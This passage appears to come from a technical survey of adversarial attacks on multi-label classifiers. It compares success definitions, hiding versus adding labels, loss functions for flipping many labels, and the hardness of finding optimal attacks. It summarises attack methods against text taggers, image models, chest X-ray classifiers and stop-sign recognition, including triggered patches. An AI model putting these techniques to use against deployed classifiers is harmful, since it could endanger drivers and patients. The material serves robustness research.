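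Some researchers nevertheless report attacks in this graded form. Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022), in *GAMA*, judge an untargeted attack by how much it lowers the model's Hamming score, an accuracy measure that gives partial credit. Song and colleagues compute Hamming loss against the attacker's desired output instead of the truth, so a low value means the attack worked, the reverse of its usual meaning. They report the loss separately for A and B, which shows whether an attack failed to change what it should have changed or disturbed what it should have left alone.

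### Images with no positive label

When a photograph contains none of the listed objects, a thresholded model can classify it correctly by returning no labels, but an attacker can make it report a bus on an empty road. This case has no equivalent in the single-label setting, where every image is assigned exactly one label.

Song and colleagues' untargeted definition and Yang and colleagues' count both work for an input with no true labels, because a false label counts as an error like any other. The definitions based on lost positives do not work for such an input. Under Qaraei and Babbar's definition, no attack can succeed, because there is no correctly predicted positive label to remove. Hu and colleagues' aim is met before the attack begins, because no true label is in the top k. But under their success measure the attack can never succeed, because every prediction contains the empty set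 and so counts as correct. They avoid this contradiction by assuming that each input has at least one true label.

Common test sets rarely expose the problem. *DeepSetNet* reports that around 700 COCO training images contain none of the 80 classes. The full training set has 82,783 images, but *Semantic Representation and Dependency Learning for Multi-Label Image Recognition* (2022) reports that the version used in multi-label work has 82,081, or 702 fewer. That version's validation set is also 367 images smaller than the full one. Researchers probably drop the images without labels. Attack studies often narrow the selection further. For example, Chen and colleagues hide a label only in images that have at least two labels, so a successful attack never leaves the output empty.

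### Images that the model already labels partly wrong

If the model misses the dog in the original photograph, its output is wrong before any attack, so the untargeted definition, read literally, would make the unaltered photograph an adversarial example of itself. Song and colleagues avoid this by restricting the definition to the labels the model gets right. In their experiments, they used only photographs on which the model got all 20 labels right.

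That filter may remove much of the data. Their Pascal VOC 2007 model had a Hamming loss of 0.0504, or about one wrong decision per photograph. If the errors were independent, only 36% of the photographs would pass. Errors probably cluster on difficult photographs, so the true share is likely higher, but the test set still over-represents photographs that are easy for the model to classify.

Qaraei and Babbar require only the targeted label to be correct before the attack. In the shorthand example, the original top five already included "typography", which is not among the article's true labels. This requirement keeps more of the data and suits an attacker who cares about one label.

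Yang and colleagues' count compares the attacked output with the truth, so it includes errors that the model made before the attack. If the model starts with two wrong labels, the count is at least two even with a budget of zero. This makes an inaccurate model look easier to attack than it is, and it explains part of the connection they find between a model's ordinary errors and its vulnerability.

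An attack can also correct a mistake. Suppose the model misses the dog, and the perturbation makes it detect the dog but miss the person. The Hamming loss is 0.05 before and after, although two decisions have changed. Comparing the new output with the old one, as Wang and colleagues do for texts, counts both changes but treats the newly detected dog as damage. If we count only the decisions that were right before the attack and wrong after it, there is one flip, the person.

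## Removing true labels and adding false ones

Counting flipped labels gives equal weight to removing a true label and adding a false one, but the two errors harm different people. If an attack hides a pedestrian from a car's camera system, the car may not brake. If it adds a false pedestrian, the car may brake when the road ahead is clear and endanger the driver behind. In a chest X-ray, hiding a disease may leave a patient untreated, while adding a false one may send a healthy person for needless tests. An attacker who wants one of these outcomes often gains nothing from the other.

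### Hiding, showing and swapping

Researchers usually call the removal of a positive label "hiding" and the addition of a negative one "showing". For the photograph of the person, bicycle and dog, with the 20 Pascal VOC labels, the main aims are:

| Aim | Example of the output wanted | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one label | bicycle, dog | 1 |
| Hide all labels | none | 3 |
| Show one label | person, bicycle, dog, bus | 1 |
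| Show all labels | all 20 | 17 |
| Swap one label for another | bicycle, dog, bus | 2 |

*Hiding All Labels for Multi-label Images* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2021) introduced the second aim, which would leave a classifier unable to recognize anything around it. Liu and colleagues pursued a looser version of the fourth aim with an attack meant to make the classifier output as many labels as possible.

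In a model with a threshold, removing a true label and adding a false one both require pushing the label's margin below zero, so neither is harder in principle. One is harder only if its labels start with larger margins or if the attacker's available changes move their logits less. Experiments on text still found a large difference in difficulty.

### Replacing words in a text

Qaraei and Babbar attacked two text-tagging models, both published by 2020. AttentionXML reads a text with a recurrent network and an attention layer, and APLC-XLNet is a fine-tuned transformer. The researchers trained each model on two datasets. AmazonCat-13K has 13,330 labels and about 1.2 million training texts, with an average of five labels per text. Wikipedia-31K has 30,938 labels but only 14,146 training texts, with an average of 19 labels per text.

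The attack needs the model's scores but not its gradients. To remove a label, it masks each word in turn and records how far the label's score falls. It then takes the most influential word, uses the language model BERT to suggest replacements that fit the sentence, and keeps the one that lowers the score most. It repeats this with the next word until the label drops out of the top five or it has changed 10% of the words. To add a label, the attack instead looks for words whose absence raises the label's score, then for replacements that raise it further.

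Each attack targeted one label. Adding a label to an arbitrary text rarely worked on two of the four combinations of model and collection, so Qaraei and Babbar also tried texts that already had a related label. They found related labels by clustering the labels according to the words in their texts. One cluster contained sailing, water sports, ships and canoeing.

| Model and collection | Removing a true label | Adding a false label, any text | Adding a false label, related text |
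|---|---|---|---|
| APLC-XLNet, Wikipedia-31K | 89.9% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| APLC-XLNet, AmazonCat-13K | 85.1% | 49.1% | 53.7% |
| AttentionXML, Wikipedia-31K | 96.7% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| AttentionXML, AmazonCat-13K | 84.4% | 2.0% | 12.1% |

Even on related texts, adding a label succeeded 31 to 74 percentage points less often than removing one. The size of the gap depended on both the model and the collection. Adding labels was easier with APLC-XLNet on AmazonCat-13K and with AttentionXML on Wikipedia-31K.

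Removal also required changing fewer words, 0.35% to 2.2% compared with 3.3% to 7.4% for addition. The similarity between the original and altered texts, measured with a sentence encoder, was 0.67 to 0.83 for removal and only 0 to 0.30 for addition. The addition scores are lowest where the attack rarely succeeded, so the averages may count failed attempts as zero. If they do, successful removals had similarities of about 0.8, and successful additions roughly 0.3 to 0.7 wherever addition worked more than occasionally. Adding labels therefore probably changed the meaning of the text more than removing them did. A large enough change can make the added label true, because a text about canoeing that gains enough words about sailing is partly about sailing.

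Qaraei and Babbar attribute the gap to the words available to the attacker. The words that support a true label are already in the text, and the attacker can weaken them by substituting near-synonyms. To add a false label, the attacker must search the whole vocabulary for words that suggest it and then fit them into the text.

The design of Qaraei and Babbar's attack probably widens the gap. BERT proposes words that suit the existing sentence, and such words seldom introduce a new topic. An attacker who could insert a sentence might add labels far more often. The low success rates of this one attack therefore don't establish that the models resist false labels. Qaraei and Babbar leave open whether a more efficient attack of this kind exists.

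### Rare labels

In both collections, a few labels are very common and a large share have only a handful of training texts. To see how frequency affects removal, Qaraei and Babbar grouped the labels by frequency and used a stricter definition of success, which required the altered text to have a similarity to the original above 0.8 and fewer than 10% of its words changed. For every combination of model and collection, the success rate was more than 30 percentage points higher for the rarest labels than for the most common.

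Changing a single word was sometimes enough to remove a true label. In a listing for a wall switch, replacing "sensor" with "camera" moved the label "motion-activated switches" from fifth place to sixth. In a description of a rust primer, replacing "steel" with "iron" moved "corrosion & rust inhibitors" from fourth to sixth. Models already tend to miss rare labels, and these results show that the rare labels they do predict are easy to remove.

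Rarity may not be the only reason rare labels are vulnerable. In all the one-word examples that Qaraei and Babbar print, the target label started in fourth or fifth place, so it had to drop only one or two places to leave the top five. If rare labels usually sit near the bottom of the top five, some of their vulnerability comes from their rank. The comparison sorts labels by frequency but doesn't control for starting rank.

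Qaraei and Babbar then retrained the models with a loss that gives more weight to rare labels:

loss = Σ_j [C_j · W_j · ℓ⁺_j + ℓ⁻_j]

Here ℓ⁺_j is the loss on label j when it is positive and ℓ⁻_j the loss when it is negative. The first factor is C_j = (1 − β) / (1 − β^n_j), where β is 0.9 and n_j is the number of training texts with the label. It equals 1 for a label with one training text, 0.15 for a label with ten and 0.10 for a label with a hundred. The second factor is W_j = 2/p_j − 1, where p_j is the estimated chance that a true label was recorded. It compensates for true labels that are missing from the training data. A label recorded half the time gets a W_j of 3. Some of the retrained models used both factors and others only W_j, depending on which gave better predictions.

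Qaraei and Babbar had designed these losses with other colleagues to improve accuracy on rare and missing labels, not to resist attacks. Still, when the team attacked the same texts again, the success rate for the rarest labels fell by 10 to 40 percentage points. On Wikipedia-31K, the most common labels became easier to remove, mostly because of "wiki" and "wikipedia". These two labels apply to more than 87% and 81% of the texts, so they had tiny weights in the new loss.

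The new loss penalizes a missed rare label more heavily but leaves the penalty for a false one unchanged, so it probably raises the scores of rare labels in general. That would make them harder to remove, but it could also make them easier to add to texts where they don't belong. The experiments with retrained models tested only removal.

### Text, the top five and label frequency

Some of the gap between removing true labels and adding false ones clearly comes from using text, because a word can only be swapped for another word, and this attack had no gradient to identify which of thousands of words would raise a given score. It is unclear how much of the gap would remain with other inputs and a different output rule.

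The top-five rule widens the gap between removing true labels and adding false ones. A Wikipedia-31K text has 19 true labels on average but only five places for them, so a small disturbance can push one out. To be added, a false label must outscore almost all of the 13,330 or 30,938 labels. If a score threshold determined the output instead, a label that slipped from fifth place to seventh might stay in, because its score may hardly have changed.

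The influence of label frequency is harder to judge. For both removing and adding labels, Qaraei and Babbar drew equal numbers of texts from each frequency group, so they weren't comparing the removal of rare labels with the addition of common ones. But equal sampling gives rare labels far more weight than they have in ordinary texts. Since rare labels are the easiest to remove, this raises the average success rate for removal.

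The experiments don't vary these features one at a time, so they can't show how much each contributes. Attacks on image classifiers differ in two of them at once, because the attacker can follow a gradient through continuous pixel values and the models use a threshold.

### Showing every label in an image

Liu and colleagues tested how many labels an attacker could add to ordinary photographs. They attacked ML-LIW, which Song and colleagues adapted from a single-label image classifier, and ML-GCN, which uses a graph of the relationships between labels. For each model, they took up to 1,000 correctly classified images from each of four collections and ran nine white-box attacks, each meant to make the model predict every label. They used only 200 images per collection for the slowest attack.

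The table gives the share of images in which three of the attacks succeeded completely, including the one that builds up momentum across steps.

| Model and collection | Labels | PGD | Momentum | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, Pascal VOC 2007 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| ML-GCN, Pascal VOC 2012 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| ML-GCN, COCO | 80 | 68.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE | 81 | 0% | 83.2% | 99.2% |
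| ML-LIW, Pascal VOC 2007 | 20 | 0% | 1.4% | 44.8% |
| ML-LIW, Pascal VOC 2012 | 20 | 53.3% | 97.3% | 42.2% |
| ML-LIW, COCO | 80 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ML-LIW, NUS-WIDE | 81 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The COCO images had an average of 1.6 true labels, so a complete success on ML-GCN means that one perturbation added about 78 false labels. In the text experiments, by contrast, adding a single label failed more often than not in almost every test. False labels are not inherently hard to add, though, because an attacker with gradients can add nearly all of them at once to some models.

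The zeros for ML-LIW on the two larger collections also need careful interpretation, because the Carlini–Wagner attack made the model report at least 65 labels for every image in both, leaving at most 15 or 16 unreported.

The attacks are hard to rank because they had different budgets. The fast gradient sign method could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it never made the classifier predict every label. PGD, which repeats that method in small steps, took 40 steps of 0.002 and so could change a value by at most 0.08, yet it made ML-GCN predict all 20 labels for at least 98.9% of the Pascal VOC images. Even 0.08 is about two and a half times the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10. The momentum attack took steps of 0.01, five times as large as PGD's, which may account for much of its advantage.

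A fair comparison of removing and adding labels would use the same model, budget and labels for both. Song and colleagues came close, but they tried to remove the most common label, "person", and to add the rarest, "sheep". Their Carlini–Wagner attack failed in 7% of attempts to remove "person" and 8% of attempts to add "sheep".

The choice of model clearly affects how easily an attack can add or remove labels. ML-GCN was the easier target for attacks that show all labels and, in *A comprehensive transplanting of black box adversarial attacks*, for black-box attacks that hide them all. It was less resistant even though it was the more accurate of the two models on unaltered images.

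### Hiding one label without gradients

Attackers who see only the final labels have a harder task, and recent work on such attacks has focused on hiding labels. In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested the same two models with their attack for hiding a single label. They used 100 images from each of two Pascal VOC collections and allowed up to 10,000 queries per image.

They compared their method with two earlier ones designed for the same situation by Kong, Luo and colleagues in *Multilabel Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Only With Predicted Labels*. The first adapts a single-label method called the boundary attack, and the second uses evolutionary search.

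| Model and collection | Chen and colleagues | Evolutionary search | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, Pascal VOC 2007 | 81% | 41% | 22% |
| ML-GCN, Pascal VOC 2012 | 91% | 51% | 35% |
| ML-LIW, Pascal VOC 2007 | 66% | 33% | 14% |
| ML-LIW, Pascal VOC 2012 | 73% | 30% | 21% |

Each test used only 100 images, so a rate of about 70% has a margin of error of roughly nine points. The advantage over the older methods is too large to be chance, but the difference between 66% and 73% could be due to chance.

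After blurring the object, Chen and colleagues' method divides the altered pixel values into 1,000 groups. For each group in turn, it restores about three quarters of the values to their originals and keeps the restoration only if the model's output still matches the target. An evolutionary search then reduces the remaining blur. On average, the successful changes had an L2 length of 13.5 to 18.6, less than half the permitted 38.8. But they were concentrated, and the largest change to a single value averaged about half the full brightness range.

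This attack removes a label by partly erasing the object behind it, just as the text attack weakens the words that support a label. Neither attack can add a label as easily. An attacker could paste a bus into the photograph and then shrink the change, but the starting image would contain a real bus, and the label would be false only once the bus was unrecognisable. With gradients, an attacker can build up evidence for a bus from faint changes spread over the whole image. The difference between removing and adding labels may therefore depend more on the attacker's access and tools than on the classifier. No experiment described here tests that explanation directly.

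### What recent attackers try to achieve

Two recent studies prioritise hiding objects, for practical reasons. In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed a printed patch for objects such as stop signs that is meant to have no effect until a trigger appears, such as a traffic cone beside the sign or coloured light shining on it. They define three aims for attacks on recognition, which are hiding an object, making a nonexistent one appear, and making the model mistake one object for another. Their tests on multi-label models cover hiding objects and making the model mistake one for another. These aims suit the road setting, where a car that doesn't recognise a stop sign may drive through the junction.

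On COCO photographs, a patch designed to hide the stop sign only when a cone was present succeeded in 92.5% of cases on one model and 93.7% on another. A second kind of patch had to hide the sign in one condition and turn it into a fire hydrant in the other. It succeeded 86% to 90% of the time in one condition but only 49% to 56% in the other. Jiang and colleagues report that turning the sign into a hydrant had the lower success rate, and suggest that harder attacks need a larger budget. Their appendix swaps the conditions for the two effects, but their results for object detectors support the main text. In the condition with the higher success rate, the detected and true positions of the sign barely overlapped, as happens when a detector misses the sign.

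In multi-label terms, turning a stop sign into a fire hydrant requires removing one label and adding another, while hiding the sign requires only the removal. The comparison is imperfect because a single patch had to produce both effects. Hiding also succeeded more often in road tests with object detectors. Under coloured light, the patch hid a stop sign in 96% to 99% of tests but made it look like a traffic light in only 59% to 69%.

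*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on models that check for 15 conditions at once. The attack passes an X-ray through an image generator and adjusts the generator's text prompt until the classifier mislabels the reconstructed image. It succeeds when the classifier marks every disease in the original as absent, regardless of its output for the other conditions. For the single-disease version of the attack, Pal and colleagues explain that they focus on missed disease because it is a clinically meaningful failure.

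The attack is less selective than this definition because it raises the binary cross-entropy over all 15 outputs, which pushes absent diseases toward "present" as well as present ones toward "absent". In one example, the classifier labeled an attacked X-ray with effusion (fluid around the lung) as emphysema, which counts as a success even though the patient still appears ill. In another, it labeled an X-ray with infiltration as "No Finding".

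Pal and colleagues also show three normal X-rays that the attack turned into apparent cases of consolidation, effusion and an enlarged heart. If "No Finding" is one of the 15 outputs, as these examples suggest, the definition of success covers this error too, because the attack removes the positive label "No Finding" when it adds a false disease. Whether an attack counts as removing or adding a label therefore depends partly on which labels the dataset's designers chose.

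The main results don't separate removed true labels from added false ones. Pal and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients with a disease above those without it. This area falls whether the model gives lower scores to patients with the disease or higher scores to those without it. On three models, the attack lowered it from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

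A clinician compared the altered X-rays with the originals and gave both the same reading for 95.9% of the images in the single-disease test, but for only 73.8% in the multi-disease test. In the other 26.2% of the multi-disease images, a disease that the model no longer detected may also have become harder for a person to see.

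## Replacing the loss and flipping as many labels as possible

Some attackers want to flip as many labels as possible, regardless of which labels or in which direction. Softmax cross-entropy is a poor loss for this goal because it can rise without changing any decision. Switching to binary cross-entropy over all the labels helps, but the attacker can apply that loss in two ways that look equivalent and behave very differently.

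### Two ways to use binary cross-entropy

An attack can raise the loss on the true labels, which is the sum of log(1 + exp(−m)) over all labels, where m is the label's margin. Alternatively, it can reverse every label, so that present becomes absent and absent becomes present, and then lower the loss on the reversed labels. Reversing a label changes the sign of its margin, so this loss is the sum of log(1 + exp(m)).

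Some attacks raise the loss on the true labels, and others lower the loss on reversed labels. The untargeted attack in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) uses PGD to raise the ordinary training loss on the true labels. One of the attacks in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* does the same for a chosen set of labels. Song and colleagues instead lower the loss on reversed labels in their version of the fast gradient sign method. Pal and colleagues use both approaches in one paper, raising the true-label loss to attack 15 conditions and lowering the reversed-label loss to attack a single disease.

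For a single label, PGD takes the same steps whether it raises the true-label loss or lowers the reversed-label loss. Both objectives lower the margin, and the sign step discards the size of the gradient. With several labels, each step depends on a weighted sum of the gradients of the margins, and the weights differ between the objectives. A label with margin m has weight σ(−m) when PGD raises the true-label loss and σ(m) when it lowers the reversed-label loss.

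A third objective drops the logarithm and lowers the sum of σ(m), the probability the model assigns to the correct decision on each label. It weights each label by σ(m) · σ(−m), which is largest at the threshold.

| Margin | Raise the true-label loss | Lower the reversed-label loss | Lower σ(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (confidently right) | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 (barely right) | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.235 |
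| −3 (already flipped) | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.045 |

Only the ratios within a column matter. Raising the true-label loss puts the most weight on the label that is already wrong, and lowering the reversed-label loss puts the most on the label furthest from flipping. Lowering σ(m) puts the most on the label that is barely right, which is usually the easiest to flip.

### Effort wasted on flipped labels

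The true-label loss grows without limit as a wrong decision becomes more confident. One label at a margin of −10 adds 10.0 to the loss, while ten labels at −0.1 add only 7.4 in total. An attacker maximizing this loss would therefore choose the single flip over the ten.

Yang and colleagues saw this in their experiments. One of their baselines repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the multi-label loss the most, and it flipped clearly fewer labels than their own search, especially at small budgets. They attribute this to the baseline pushing initially wrong decisions even further from the threshold. But according to their supplement, they made this comparison only on inputs where every label was correct before the attack. The baseline must therefore have wasted its effort on labels that flipped early in the attack.

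The same problem occurs in semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel and one perturbation must change 100,000 decisions or more. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) points out that cross-entropy gradients are largest on misclassified pixels, which in the worst case stops the attack from flipping pixels that are still classified correctly. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) write in *TsallisPGD* that early attacks with this flaw led researchers to believe segmentation models were inherently more robust than classifiers. Stronger attacks later showed that segmentation models were about as vulnerable.

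Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, analysed the problem for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Each node has a single class, but the attacker has one budget of edge changes for the whole graph. On large graphs, the cross-entropy often rose while accuracy stayed the same. They proposed that a good loss should not reward pushing a decision that is already wrong, and that among the correct decisions it should push hardest on those nearest the boundary. Cross-entropy fails the first condition, and the hinge loss of the Carlini–Wagner attack fails the second because it pushes every unflipped decision equally hard, so the attack can use the whole budget on confident ones.

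Computing the cross-entropy only over decisions that are still correct made a greedy attack more than 200% stronger but barely helped PGD. Geisler and colleagues suggest that PGD gains little because this loss ignores a node once it has flipped. When projection then shrinks the perturbation to fit the budget, the node can cross back over the boundary, and the next step has to flip it again. They therefore relaxed their first requirement and used the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, which keeps pushing a flipped decision until it is safely past the boundary.

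In 2026, Heijmans and colleagues wrote a closely related loss for payment networks with 11 labels per account. It averages σ(m), which equals ½ + ½ tanh(m/2), so it applies the same curve at half the steepness to each label separately. Their experiments don't show how much this loss helps, because they compare the attack only with random rewiring, not with the same attack using a different loss.

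The threshold isn't always the best place to concentrate. Matyasko and colleagues use a family of losses with one adjustable parameter, q:

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

Here p is the probability of the correct class. As q approaches 1, the loss becomes cross-entropy. At q = 0 the loss is 1 − p, so for a yes-or-no decision, raising it is the same as lowering σ(m). The gradient peaks at roughly p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.5 for q = 0 and 0.67 for q = −1, so a lower q directs the attack toward pixels with higher p.

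They found that no fixed q was best for every dataset, model and budget. Their final attack starts with q below 0 so that it works on confident pixels first, then raises q to 1 over 300 steps. Averaged over all their tests, it ranked first among the six attacks they compared.

### Two labels that cannot both flip

Lowering the reversed-label loss avoids wasting effort on labels that have flipped, but it can leave the attacker with no flips at all. Suppose the input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both starting at 0, and the attacker may change each by at most 1. Two positive labels have the scores

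person: 1.5 − x₁ − x₂

bicycle: 1.5 − x₁ + x₂

Moving to (1, 1) takes the person score to −0.5 and removes that label, while moving to (1, −1) removes the bicycle label. An attack within the budget can flip at most one of the two labels, because the average of their scores is 1.5 − x₁, which can't go below 0.5.

An attacker who minimizes the reversed-label loss flips no labels. Raising x₁ lowers both scores, so x₁ goes to 1. Changing x₂ lowers one score and raises the other. The gradient weights each score by σ(m), which is larger for the higher score, so the attack moves x₂ back to 0 whenever it drifts away. The attack ends at (1, 0), with both scores at 0.5 and neither label flipped. Extra steps or new starting points would not help, because (1, 0) is the global minimum of this loss within the budget. The loss is 1.95 at (1, 0) and 2.18 at (1, 1), where a label has flipped.

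Raising the true-label loss and lowering σ(m) both put more weight on the lower score here, so they widen any gap between the two scores. If x₂ starts slightly above 0, as it might after a random start, both attacks end at (1, 1) and remove the person label.

The order changes if the attacker may move each number by 2. The attack on the reversed-label loss continues to (2, 0), where both scores are −0.5 and both labels have flipped. Raising the true-label loss keeps pushing the person score down after that label has flipped, and the attack ends at (2, 2) with the bicycle still predicted. Lowering σ(m) flips the person label first. Once that label is well past the threshold, its weight drops and the attack starts lowering the bicycle score.

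| Objective | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the true-label loss | (1, 1), one flip | (2, 2), one flip |
| Lower the reversed-label loss | (1, 0), no flips | (2, 0), two flips |
| Lower σ(m) | (1, 1), one flip | (2, 0), two flips |

Lowering σ(m) works best in this example, but it can neglect labels with large margins, a weakness the example doesn't show. A label with a margin of 10 gets a weight of only 0.00005, so the attack barely changes its score while any other label is closer to the threshold. When the budget is large enough to flip every label, the reversed-label loss may work better because it weights labels more evenly.

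### Stranded labels in real models

*Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, Van Thiel's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found the same pattern in image classifiers. The aim was to change as many of the model's original decisions as possible within an L∞ budget. The plain attack used the momentum version of the fast gradient sign method to lower the reversed-label loss over all labels. On one COCO photograph, at a budget of 0.02, it moved 14 of the 80 labels most of the way to the threshold, to probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5, without flipping them.

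Van Thiel tried two remedies. The first, SLAM, still targets every label but mixes two losses:

w · (reversed-label loss) + (1 − w) · (sum of σ(m))

The value of w is half the share of labels that the attacker expects to flip. At w = 0, the weight peaks at the threshold. At w = 0.25, it peaks at a margin of about 0.7, and at w = 0.5 it has no peak, so the most confident labels get the most weight. To estimate the number of flips, van Thiel ran trial attacks on the model, recorded how many labels flipped as the budget grew, and fitted a curve to the results.

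The second remedy, CLASS, targets only some of the labels. Van Thiel varied how many of the labels closest to the threshold were targeted and got the best results when about 60% of them flipped. CLASS therefore targets about 1.66 times as many labels as the attacker expects to flip. It can rank labels by closeness to the threshold alone, or also by how strongly their scores move together under attack.

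The table gives the average number of flips over 100 COCO images for a convolutional model called ASL. The last column is for CLASS ranked by closeness alone.

| Budget | Plain attack | SLAM | Random subset | Closest labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.33 | 7.01 | 4.53 | 10.00 |
| 0.003 | 13.29 | 17.01 | 13.71 | 20.39 |
| 0.006 | 41.71 | 43.17 | 41.64 | 44.06 |
| 0.012 | 70.47 | 70.08 | all labels | all labels |
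| 0.031 | 79.76 | 79.65 | all labels | all labels |

At the smallest budget, targeting the closest labels more than doubled the number of flips. Targeting a random subset of the same size barely helped, so the gain came from choosing the right labels. At budgets of 0.012 and above, the recommended subset included all 80 labels, which made CLASS identical to the plain attack.

The smallest budget, 0.001, is about a quarter of one brightness level, so saving the picture as an 8-bit image would erase most of the change. At 0.006, or one and a half levels, the advantage of CLASS was down to 6%. At the largest budget, 0.031, which is about 8/255, the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10, the plain attack flipped almost every label. For this undefended model, the choice of loss therefore hardly matters at the budgets most researchers use.

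Replacing the loss matters more for models that are harder to attack. For Query2Label, a transformer trained on the 81 labels of NUS-WIDE, SLAM raised the average number of flipped labels from 7.09 to 11.48 at a budget of 0.011, which is nearly three brightness levels. At a budget of 0.093, it raised the average from 33.46 to 38.05. On Pascal VOC 2007, with a budget of one brightness level, CLASS raised the average for the ASL model from 1.16 to 2.26.

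CLASS can also reduce the number of flips, as it did for the ASL model on NUS-WIDE, where flips fell from 28.33 to 22.33 with a budget of 0.014. Van Thiel attributes this to the model's probabilities, which are a poor guide to how easily a label flips. Among absent labels, the correlation between probability and ease of flipping was −0.05 for this model and dataset, compared with 0.72 to 0.76 for three other combinations. The subset was probably also too small, since a random subset did even worse, with 18.88 flips. CLASS also fixes its targets before the attack begins, whereas SLAM, which reached 31.52 flips in the same test, adjusts its weights as the margins change.

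A simulation in the thesis, with two inputs and five decision boundaries, shows why the budget matters. Lowering σ(m) crosses two boundaries within either budget. Lowering the reversed-label loss crosses none within the smaller budget but all five within the larger one.

Van Thiel also ran three earlier multi-label attacks on Query2Label with COCO. None of them can be given a fixed budget, so for each comparison van Thiel set the plain attack's budget to the largest pixel change the earlier attack had made. The multi-label Carlini–Wagner attack flipped 76.62 labels against the plain attack's 73.20, but it changed some pixel values by about a third of the full brightness range. An attack based on linear programming flipped 12.03 labels against the plain attack's 46.51, and the adapted DeepFool flipped 8.62 against 40.82.

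All these counts are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. On NUS-WIDE, the plain attack's average for the ASL model fell from 69.21 flips at a budget of 0.086 to 65.02 at 0.144. Every perturbation that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, so the largest possible number of flips can't fall as the budget grows, and the attack must have missed better perturbations at the larger budget.

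### Why the best set is hard to find

Finding the maximum number of labels an attack can flip is difficult even when every score is a linear function of the input. Flipping a label then means satisfying one linear inequality in the perturbation δ. If the attacker chooses which labels to flip, a linear program can quickly determine whether any δ within an L∞ budget flips them all. A linear single-label model with K classes requires at most K − 1 such checks, one for each wrong class, whereas a multi-label model with L labels has 2^L possible sets of labels to flip, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ for the 80 labels of COCO.

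No known method avoids this explosion in every case. Finding the largest group of linear inequalities that can all hold at once is called the Maximum Feasible Subsystem problem. It is NP-hard, so computer scientists believe that no algorithm can always solve it in polynomial time. In *Faster Maximum Feasible Subsystem Solutions for Dense Constraint Matrices*, Fakhar Firouzeh, Chinneck and Rajan (2021) note that exact methods work only on relatively small instances, so they use a heuristic. It measures how badly the inequalities conflict and removes the ones likely to be causing the conflict until the rest can all hold.

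Flipping as many labels as possible remains hard even with a small budget. Suppose every label sits almost at its threshold. A label then flips whenever δ has any component in the direction that lowers its margin, so only the direction of δ matters. The attacker has to find the direction that lowers as many margins as possible. This is the densest hemisphere problem, where the goal is to find the half of a sphere that contains the most points from a given set. *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (2019) shows that even approximating the answer is hard when the number of dimensions is unrestricted, although efficient methods exist for any fixed number of dimensions.

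These results concern the worst case, and a particular photograph may be much easier. If the budget is large enough to flip all the labels, the attacker doesn't have to choose a subset. Van Thiel's ranking by closeness alone requires only a sort. Choosing a subset becomes NP-hard when the ranking also accounts for how pairs of labels move together, so van Thiel used a limited tree search for that version. It did noticeably better on only one of the five combinations of model and dataset, Query2Label on COCO, where it raised the average number of flips at a budget of 0.024 from 30.91 to 33.70.

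### Attackability

For one input x, the count that Yang and colleagues use to measure vulnerability is

C(x) = max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of the number of labels with m_j(x + δ) ≤ 0

The classifier's attackability is the average of C(x) over inputs. *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (2021), a later paper by the same researchers on how attacks transfer between labels, uses the same measure.

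Computing C(x) exactly is infeasible, so a greedy search estimates it. The search starts with an empty set of target labels. At each step, it estimates the input's distance from each remaining label's threshold by dividing the size of the label's score by the length of its gradient. It then adds a label chosen at random from those with the smallest estimated distances and runs a targeted attack on the enlarged set. The search stops when the perturbation reaches the budget.

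The ratio of a label's score to its gradient length is a better guide to how easily the label flips than the score alone. A label with a score of 2 and a gradient of length 10 is about 0.2 from its threshold, while one with a score of 1 and a gradient of length 2 is about 0.5 away, so the more confident decision is easier to flip. This may explain why probabilities were a poor guide in van Thiel's NUS-WIDE test, since they leave out the gradient.

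Using the ratio as a shortcut also takes much less computing than a full greedy search, which would run a separate attack for every candidate label in every round. Building a set of five targets from 20 labels takes 94 attacks with the full search and four with the shortcut. Yang and colleagues tested both on spyware apps, proteins, Pascal VOC photographs and satellite images. The shortcut flipped about as many labels as the full search or more, and both beat random selection.

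Yang and colleagues also give a guarantee that the greedy search achieves at least a quarter of the best possible score. The score is the number of targeted labels minus the squared length of the perturbation, so achieving a quarter of it doesn't necessarily mean achieving a quarter of the possible flips. The proof replaces the network with a linear approximation and requires diminishing returns, which means that adding a label to a larger set never brings a greater benefit than adding it to a smaller one. Two labels to which the network gives identical scores seem to violate this, because once the first has flipped, the second flips without further perturbation. Yang and colleagues also say that their search benefits when flipping one label helps to flip another. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

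For a linear model with weight matrix W, their theory also links vulnerability to attack with the spectral norm ‖W‖, the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The average loss under attack is at most the ordinary loss plus ε‖W‖ (or plus ε if ‖W‖ is below 1). The spectral norm also limits the number of flips, because an attack can change the vector of scores by at most ‖W‖ε in L2 norm. The attacker can therefore flip a set of labels only if their squared margins sum to at most ‖W‖²ε².

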